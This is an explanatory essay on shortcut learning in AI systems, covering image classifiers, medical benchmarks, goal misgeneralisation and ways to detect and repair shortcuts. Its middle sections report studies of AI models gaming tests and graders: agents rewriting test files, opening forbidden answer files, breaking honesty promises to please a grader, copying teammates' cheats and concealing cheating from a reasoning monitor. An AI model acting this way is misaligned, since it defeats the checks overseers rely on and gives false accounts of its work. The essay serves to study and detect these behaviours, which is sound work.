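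One attempted fix, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, raised its score by 9 points on an earlier, looser set of questions. On the matched pairs, it only made the model apply absent requirements more often. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that prompting closes much of the gap on their own benchmark. But every item in it contains a trap, so a higher score could come from better reasoning or from treating every question as a trap.

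Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on plans that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that invite calculation. Models could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the surrounding task, which helps to rule out plain ignorance. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still went along with the plan on 44.0% of items, compared with 27.1% where it identified the problem and declined. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error on 54.8% of items. The researchers selected items that made models fail, so these rates do not measure how common the error is in everyday use.

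Newer models answer the original question correctly. In Opper AI's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose to drive. In another Opper AI comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 first argued for walking, then changed its answer after seeing the other models' replies. One correct answer per model is weak evidence, especially for a question this famous. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", so it may have recognised the puzzle.

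Less familiar versions of the car wash question are more informative. In July 2026 Li and colleagues asked ten models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, and on average they chose driving only 46% of the time. On the 16 scenarios where an object had to be at the destination, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. The failure is therefore not universal among strong models, but a model that answers the car wash question correctly may still fail elsewhere.

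### Medical image tests passed without the image

Developers often test multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with multiple-choice questions about medical scans. The patient's age, the symptoms or the wrong options can reveal the answer without the scan. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) removed the images from such tests and found that leading models still answered many questions correctly. Because some of these questions could be answered from the text alone, the researchers also selected a set that should have required the image. Several models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

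When models succeed without an image, the text must contain usable cues, but the models may not rely on those cues when the image is present. A doctor might also guess well from the case history and then look at the scan. Gu and colleagues came closer to testing this by keeping the text and replacing the image with one that matched a different option. A model that relied on the image should have switched to the new correct answer, but accuracy fell sharply for the strongest models.

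*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, when asked about an image that nobody had attached, sometimes described it in detail and reported signs of disease rather than just guessing an answer. These descriptions are fabricated, much like the invented comparisons with earlier scans, and they make the shortcut harder to notice because they look like visual evidence for the answer.

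The researchers also trained a small model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the images, and it ranked first on that benchmark. This shows how much the text reveals about the answers, but not how much any other model relies on it. The leading models' scores dropped markedly when the researchers told them that the image was missing and asked them to guess. The questions and answer options were the same, so the models had drawn more from the text when they answered as if they could see the image.

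## What do shortcuts look like when a model is trained by reward?

A chest X-ray classifier learns from images labeled with the right answer. For tasks such as playing a game or repairing a program, developers often have no answer for the model to copy but can score what it does, so they use reinforcement learning (RL). The model, called an agent if it acts over many steps, attempts the task many times. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader usually scores the result, regardless of how the agent reached it.

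Training by reward allows two faults. In **reward hacking**, the agent exploits a loophole in the score to get a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In **goal misgeneralisation**, the score was right throughout training, but the agent learned a different goal that coincided with the intended one, and it pursues that goal competently in new conditions. Developers can remove a reward hack by closing the loophole, but to fix goal misgeneralisation they have to change the situations in which the agent trains.

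### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

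In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every level, so the agent could learn either rule and score equally well. Position and shape were similarly interchangeable for the star-and-moon network in training. But an agent also learns skills, and here the skills still worked after the change. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. A capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause. Its failure is also harder to spot, because an agent that finishes every level appears to be working.

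Their formal definition requires that the reward in the new environment be low, and that the agent's behaviour be more probable if it is optimising some reward than if it is following a policy with no goal. They could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world. In CoinRun they inferred the goal from behaviour, which left some ambiguity, since the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of going right. Further experiments suggested that it was going right. The agents also missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin still had a little influence.

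More varied training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until that area was quite large.

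An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in its own right. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

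### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that sorts lists, and tests it on the list 3, 1, 2. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes the test without sorting anything. Agents also rewrite the test files or exploit flaws in the program that grades them. Training can make such shortcuts routine. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles along with a file of answers that they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time.

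Finished models take shortcuts much less often, but the rate varies with the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

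The start-up Gray Swan measured cheating across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and several models from other companies were above 10%. Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that often has opportunities to cheat. If it had 100 opportunities and an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each, the probability that it would cheat at least once would be 55%. At 4.1%, the probability would be 98%.

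These figures do not give a fixed ranking of models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Following the grader

A model that hacks its reward may have learned either a single trick or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

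The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one thing and users or developers who preferred another. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

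In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its work only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It changed its behaviour because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Both copies of the earlier version broke the promise less often than before, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. The gap between copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

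Neutral questions of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use, gave a similar result. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run. Training for one kind of cheating also had a broad effect. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points in an existing version that had learned in training to cheat on tests.

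It is unclear how general this effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. That test was one person's course project, but the o3 trend also comes from a single training run.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that signs of grading can act as a cue for bad behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This version cheated readily on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary version did. The researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that a grader would score the answer and making the grader visible. A safety test without those signs would have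 missed the problem.

### Why varied training may not help

Training on varied levels corrected the CoinRun agent because going right no longer earned the reward. Varied environments don't correct reward-seeking in the same way, because it still earns the reward wherever the model can tell what the grader checks.

Some researchers use the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to describe how a trait spreads in training. In its simplest form:

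change in a trait's share = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. The average reward is 0.52, and the covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.016. If attempts multiply in proportion to their reward, the share that reason about the grader rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 points, to 23%, even if nobody rewards the reasoning itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this in a toy model, where a trait that played no part in the reward rose when it was correlated with good actions and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that never appeared in the model's attempts could not spread.

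Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, if a model makes 10,000 training attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced in all of them. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced in only 100. A habit of working out what the grader checks can still be reinforced in all 10,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

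*Physics of RL* adds that, in its model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The o3 results fit this hypothesis but do not test it, because they track the amount of training, not its variety. If the hypothesis holds, developers face a trade-off, because varied training removes narrow shortcuts but would also encourage reward-seeking, which is a general shortcut.

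### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread between agents through the text they read, without any further training. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, many of them in teams that shared a record of each member's code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

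Even with an empty record, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance implies permission, or because its code works. Vaid separated these explanations by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents copied the cheat without it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated.

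Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the label experiments, because chance decided who had a cheating neighbour only at the start. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

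The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

### Detecting it

Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, catch the simplest hacks. For example, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 fails when the input list is 5, 4. But honest mistakes also fail hidden tests, so a failure does not prove cheating. The tests also don't always stay hidden. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a version of o3 added irrelevant code because a grading file in its working environment checked for it.

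Only forbidden code can pass Vaid's faulty test, so a pass can't be confused with an honest mistake. The test's weakness is that a model may recognise the trap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests made those models look worse than they were, though models that scored better still tended to behave better in use.

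Developers can also compare the score with an independent measure of the goal. For CoinRun, that means counting coins collected as well as levels finished. The two counts agree until someone moves the coin, so the comparison works only if developers have thought of a condition in which the two goals lead to different behavior. For code, a reviewer can judge whether the program solves the problem. If developers then use the reviewer's verdict as the reward, it is no longer independent, and a reward-seeking model can aim to satisfy the reviewer instead. Højmark and colleagues' method has a similar limit. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

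Reading transcripts can reveal intentions that a score cannot. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to them, which was a misreading rather than a hack. But written reasoning is incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without mentioning the grader. Reasoning can also be too convoluted to interpret. By the end of one capabilities-focused run, OpenAI found it hard to tell in some scenarios whether the model had concluded it was being tested.

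Punishing a model for cheating found in its transcripts can make the transcripts less useful for detecting cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect agents' cheating by reading their reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward and trained hard against it, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Goodfire instead used a probe on the model's internal activations to penalise reward hacking during training. The company says this sharply reduced cheating, but Booth notes that Goodfire has tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

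## How can a shortcut be detected, and can it be trained away?

An agent's transcript may show how it cheated, but most classifiers return only a label or a probability. Engineers can look for the cues a classifier uses by comparing its accuracy across groups of cases, altering its inputs, mapping the pixels that affect its answer, or training probes on its activations. Any of these methods can mislead. Most of them, and most methods for removing a shortcut, also require someone to suspect a particular cue first.

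### Accuracy by subgroup

Take the cow and camel task again, with 1,000 test images in which 95% of the backgrounds match the animal. A classifier that gets 950 of them right could have these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 465 | 98% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 460 | 97% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 10 | 40% |
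| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The worst-group accuracy is 40%, but cows on sand are so rare that they barely affect the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same figures for a real network. The network classified celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset by hair colour, with 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst of four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, accounted for only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

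Subgroup accuracy shows where a model fails but not why. A group can score badly because its cases are harder, with no shortcut involved. Small groups also give imprecise scores. For example, 10 right out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 59%. Someone must also think of the background as a possible cue and label it in every test image.

### Removing part of the input

To test for a shortcut, engineers can delete the part of the input that should matter, as in the medical tests without scans. If the model still succeeds, it can answer from the remaining cues, but it may not rely on them when it has the full input.

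Deleting the suspected cue is a more direct test. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on images of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of them on the matching water or land background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, so the backgrounds had caused most of its errors.

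A model still receives a blanked-out area as input, however, and may base its prediction on it. In another of the researchers' datasets, the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture, and they blacked out the digit to remove it. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network could have treated the black area as a 1 and kept using the shortcut.

### Changing one feature

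Changing the cue and leaving everything else alone avoids the blank. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text classifiers. Their tool works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a yes/no rule that a computer can run, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
2. The tool runs the rules on the training data and keeps those that go with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data.
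3. It checks whether the classifier gives that answer unusually often when the pattern is present but the answer is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second one checks the result. The tool then measures how far the classifier's probability for the answer falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter, including word overlap and negation. The rewriting test confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the associated answer were ten times as high in the data. Neither model depended on this pattern, so a strong association in the data is poor evidence that a model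 uses it.

They also ran the tool on classifiers of positive and negative reviews, where the words most associated with the label mostly express the sentiment itself. It correctly reported no shortcut among the 13 patterns it could test. However, a manual check of 100 rewrites found six that had changed which answer was right. When patterns occur together, the tool also removes them in a single edit, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes.

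In their work on synthetic speech, Rubio and colleagues count a cue as a shortcut if the way the data were collected ties it to the label and the model's internal representation responds to it when the genuine evidence stays the same. They compared two detectors, one of which had trained on recordings with some of the silences trimmed. The measure was a weighted cost of errors, and they reported its relative rise:

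relative rise = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

Adding four seconds of noise to the start of the fake recordings gave a relative rise of 66 for the ordinary detector and 0.42 for the other. A telephone codec, which causes an ordinary distribution shift, gave similar rises for both, 0.81 for the ordinary detector and 0.68 for the other.

The first comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because the ordinary detector started from a cost of 0.004 and the repaired one from 0.203. After the edit, both had a cost of nearly 0.3. The ordinary detector clearly depended on the stretches without speech, but the repair had made the other detector much worse on unaltered recordings. The repaired detector did better than the ordinary one (about 0.18 against 0.27) when the researchers added the noise to both real and fake recordings.

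### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects the model's output, and it can suggest a cue to test, as DeGrave and colleagues' maps of COVID-19 X-rays did. But a map can look convincing without describing the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data, and compared them with edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. The check, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) explains, is to replace the model and see whether the map for the same image changes.

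Even a faithful map describes only one image, and a person still has to recognise the cue it shows. For example, networks can detect a patient's sex in a brain scan, but people cannot reliably see it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, propose a statistical test called OSCAR for such cases. In one of their examples, a model that looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays may be using the patient's sex. The test needs two more models, one that predicts sex from the X-rays and a reference model that learned the medical task from data in which sex and disease were unrelated.

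For each model, OSCAR makes heat maps of all the test images, divides them into squares and ranks the squares by their typical importance. It then predicts the rankings of the suspect model and the sex model from that of the reference model, and correlates what is left over:

partial correlation = correlation(leftover of suspect model, leftover of sex model)

A high partial correlation means the suspect model and the sex model share a pattern of attention that the medical task does not explain. Achara and colleagues trained a suspect model on 10,000 X-rays in which nearly all the women and almost none of the men had fluid. The partial correlation was 0.90 with one network design and 0.76 with another. It fell towards zero as they added exceptions to the training data, so the test responds to the strength of the shortcut.

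This evidence is still correlational, because two models can use the same image region for different reasons. OSCAR also needs aligned images and a label for the suspected attribute. It can test whether a model uses sex, but it would not identify sex as an attribute to test.

### Probes

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a cue, but not that the model uses it. In Achara and colleagues' X-ray experiment, a probe predicted the patient's sex from the biased model's activations with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the reference model's with 0.91, even though the reference model was much more accurate in its worst group. The probe could therefore hardly distinguish the model with the shortcut from the one without it.

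Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, therefore compares two probes, one trained to read the correct answer and one to read the cue. Each probe is a list of weights, which defines a direction among the activations. Entanglement is the size of the cosine of the angle between the directions:

entanglement = |cos(w_answer, w_cue)|

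Entanglement is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The study is small, with two models of about one billion parameters, three cues (two of them artificial) and main results from a single random seed. In one test, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples followed this rule, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on normally written text was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the rule, and entanglement was high. In another test, each text began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", depending on its label. Probes detected this cue almost perfectly, but entanglement was low, and Singh concludes that the cue did little harm.

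The results only partly support that conclusion. For Llama, the speaker labels produced a gap of about 30 points between tests with and without the cue, twice the gap for word overlap, although entanglement was in a similar range for both cues. Singh also penalised entanglement during training, which raised accuracy without the cue by exactly 10.0 points in each of the four runs that used capitals or word overlap. Separate runs would rarely agree so closely, so the size of the effect needs replication.

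### Training for the worst group

If developers know which group each training example belongs to, they can change what training minimises. Standard training minimises the average loss, in which cows on sand count for only 2.5% of the total. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks in 2019, replaces the average with a maximum:

choose parameters θ to minimise max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

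Whichever group is doing worst then determines the objective, however small it is.

At first this barely helped on two of their three datasets. A large network can memorise its training examples, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so the maximum is close to zero too and there is nothing left to correct. Group DRO made a large difference only when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on test data:

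| Dataset | Standard, full training | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs with negation | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Stopping early was not enough by itself, since with the standard objective it reduced worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on the birds and 25.0% on hair colour. Early-stopped group DRO had an average accuracy about 1 to 4 points lower than full standard training.

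### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with grey backgrounds showed that the network could already recognise the birds, so the fault lay mainly in how its last layer weighted bird and background. For a repair that needed less computation, they froze the rest of the network and refitted only that layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group.

This works only if the network has learned the core feature, and they found that it often has. In some of their tests with digits, the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training and the network scored 0% on its worst group, but a refitted last layer could still read the second picture accurately. The exception was when the second picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored the photograph under the digit, may therefore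 have learned little about it that refitting could recover. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve results on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to spurious cues.

### Generative classifiers

Both repairs need group labels. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, propose a kind of classifier that doesn't. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the input is given each label, and converts it with Bayes' rule:

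p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y)

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. It adds noise to the test image, has the model predict the noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. The text classifier puts each possible label in front of the passage and chooses the label that makes the passage most probable under a language model.

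Suppose the picture shows a cow on sand, cows and camels are equally common, and each animal appears on its usual background 95% of the time. Sand is then 19 times as likely with a camel as with a cow. Suppose also that shape and background are otherwise independent clues. If the model has learned shape well enough to estimate that this outline is 1,000 times as likely for a cow as for a camel, the combined odds favour a cow by 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1. If it estimates that the outline is only four times as likely for a cow, the odds favour a camel by 19 to 4.

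An ideal discriminative classifier would reach the same odds. The proposed advantage of a generative classifier comes from training. Once a discriminative classifier has learned to use the background, learning shape as well reduces its loss very little. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole picture, so it can't minimize its loss by learning the background alone.

Li and colleagues tested this on five datasets. In the table, the hard test measures accuracy in the worst group, except for the tissue slides, where it measures accuracy on slides from a new hospital. The satellite test also uses images from a different period. "Best alternative" is the best score among three other methods meant to counter shortcuts.

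| Dataset | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Hard test: standard | Hard test: best alternative | Hard test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
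| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every hard test, though by only half a point on hair colour, and it lost nearly 11 points on the ordinary test for toxic comments. The large gain on birds partly reflects a weak baseline, because every model started from scratch and without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues' network had first trained on a large photo collection, and it reached 73.8% in its worst group with standard training. Without group labels, the last-layer method, one of the alternatives, could also balance only the classes, not the groups.

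Further experiments support the explanation. On toxic comments, the discriminative model soon stopped getting a training signal from majority examples, while the generative model kept getting one. A language model trained to predict the text and then the label still had a worst-group accuracy of about 35%, so learning to model text is not enough by itself. Larger discriminative image networks did no better either.

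In a simplified setting with normally distributed features, the generative method made almost no use of the shortcut after as few as 16 examples when the core feature was highly consistent. When the core feature was noisier, it did worse than the discriminative method on both kinds of test. Similarly, the sand outweighs the cow's outline if the outline is only weak evidence.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reach the opposite conclusion for text. They first compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data, and the generative one relied more on the shortcut. They then rewrote reviews so that positive ones were usually in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the reviews followed this pattern, a generative GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy close to zero, compared with about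 27% for BERT. On the toxic-comment dataset that Li and colleagues used, the generative model did worse than BERT at every size. At the largest size, it scored 36.7% and BERT scored 42.2%.

The two studies also disagree about putting the label last, which raised the largest model's worst-group accuracy to 54.0% in Kasa and colleagues' experiment. They may disagree partly because they handled the rarity of toxic comments differently. Li and colleagues chose their models by accuracy averaged over the two classes, and those models lost some overall accuracy. Kasa and colleagues chose theirs by a score that gives the common class more weight. Their smallest generative model scored 88.6% overall and 0% in its worst group, the same as another of their models, which suggests that both called every comment harmless. If so, these models failed to learn the task rather than learning a shortcut. Kasa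 and colleagues' result on artificial data does not have this problem, because its classes are balanced, so it still shows that modelling p(x|y) does not protect against shortcuts in general.

Another obstacle is that a diffusion classifier has to process each image many times for every possible label. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation this requires "currently impractically high".

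### Finding the cue automatically

Some methods avoid group labels by using the model's training errors to identify examples from rare groups. They fail when the shortcut works so well that the model makes too few errors to learn from. In Singh's test with capital letters, Llama made only 7 errors on 10,000 training examples.

Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's yes/no rules as group labels to retrain BERT's last layer on toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-made labels, a difference within the variation between runs. A simpler search for single telltale words, with the same statistical filter, reached 68.2%, so much of the benefit did not depend on the language model's more elaborate patterns. With a different repair method, single words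 gave better results than UNMASK's rules.

The best fix also varied with the task. On HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, retraining the last layer did not help. The most effective method trained BERT alongside a second model that was given only the shortcut patterns, and raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

Two other proposals look for candidate shortcuts inside the model. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, 2025) traces a text classifier's intermediate decisions back to particular words, then switches off the attention heads involved, which pass information between words. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, 2025) reports higher accuracy, both on average and on the worst-performing group, with little human labelling.

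Automated discovery still misses cues. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups in the toxic-comment data but not "male" or "female", and the tool cannot find cues, such as topic or tone, that cannot be written as yes/no rules. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on examples of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the kind of data developers use to test graders for reward training. They found that length and formatting often correlated with which answer was preferred. In the part of the data about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter, and they could not tell whether that part had no shortcuts or only ones their rules could not express.

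A repair that works without group labels still has to be checked, and the check may require those labels. Li and colleagues trained and selected their classifiers without group labels, but they needed them to measure performance on the worst-performing group.

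## Why do language models make things up?

A language model composes its answer word by word, whereas a classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and the language model can produce a name, date or citation that nobody has ever written down. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described an example on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any chat, and the model continued with "pickleball", though nothing in the prompt pointed to that sport.

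The guess results from how developers train these models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting base model gives a probability to every possible continuation, and so to every complete text. After "plays the sport of", writers nearly always name a sport, so an admission of ignorance is a bad prediction. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and try to remove such guesses.

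Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to fabrication even if the training text contained no false statements, and that post-training fails to remove it because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

### From judging text to writing it

The first argument compares generating valid text with classifying a given text as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier, because the probability it assigns to a text can determine how the text is classified. A model that often misclassifies texts must also often generate invalid ones.

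Take all the plausible texts of some kind, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judge faces a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

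- err is the model's error rate as a writer, meaning the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.
- err_iiv is its error rate as a judge on the "Is it valid?" test.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures how far the model departs from its source. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the source that consist of texts the judge would accept.

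The proof covers the judge's two possible mistakes. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so a model whose judge accepts many errors also writes errors often. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives a low probability to texts that make up part of the source. Unless δ is large, the model's output contains about as much low-probability text as the source does. Low-probability valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of its low-probability text is errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the judge's test.

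Suppose a model has learned nothing about birthdays and gives every date the same probability for every person. Each statement falls just below the cut-off, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong on half the test. With err_iiv at 0.5, δ at zero and |V|/|E| at 1/364, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

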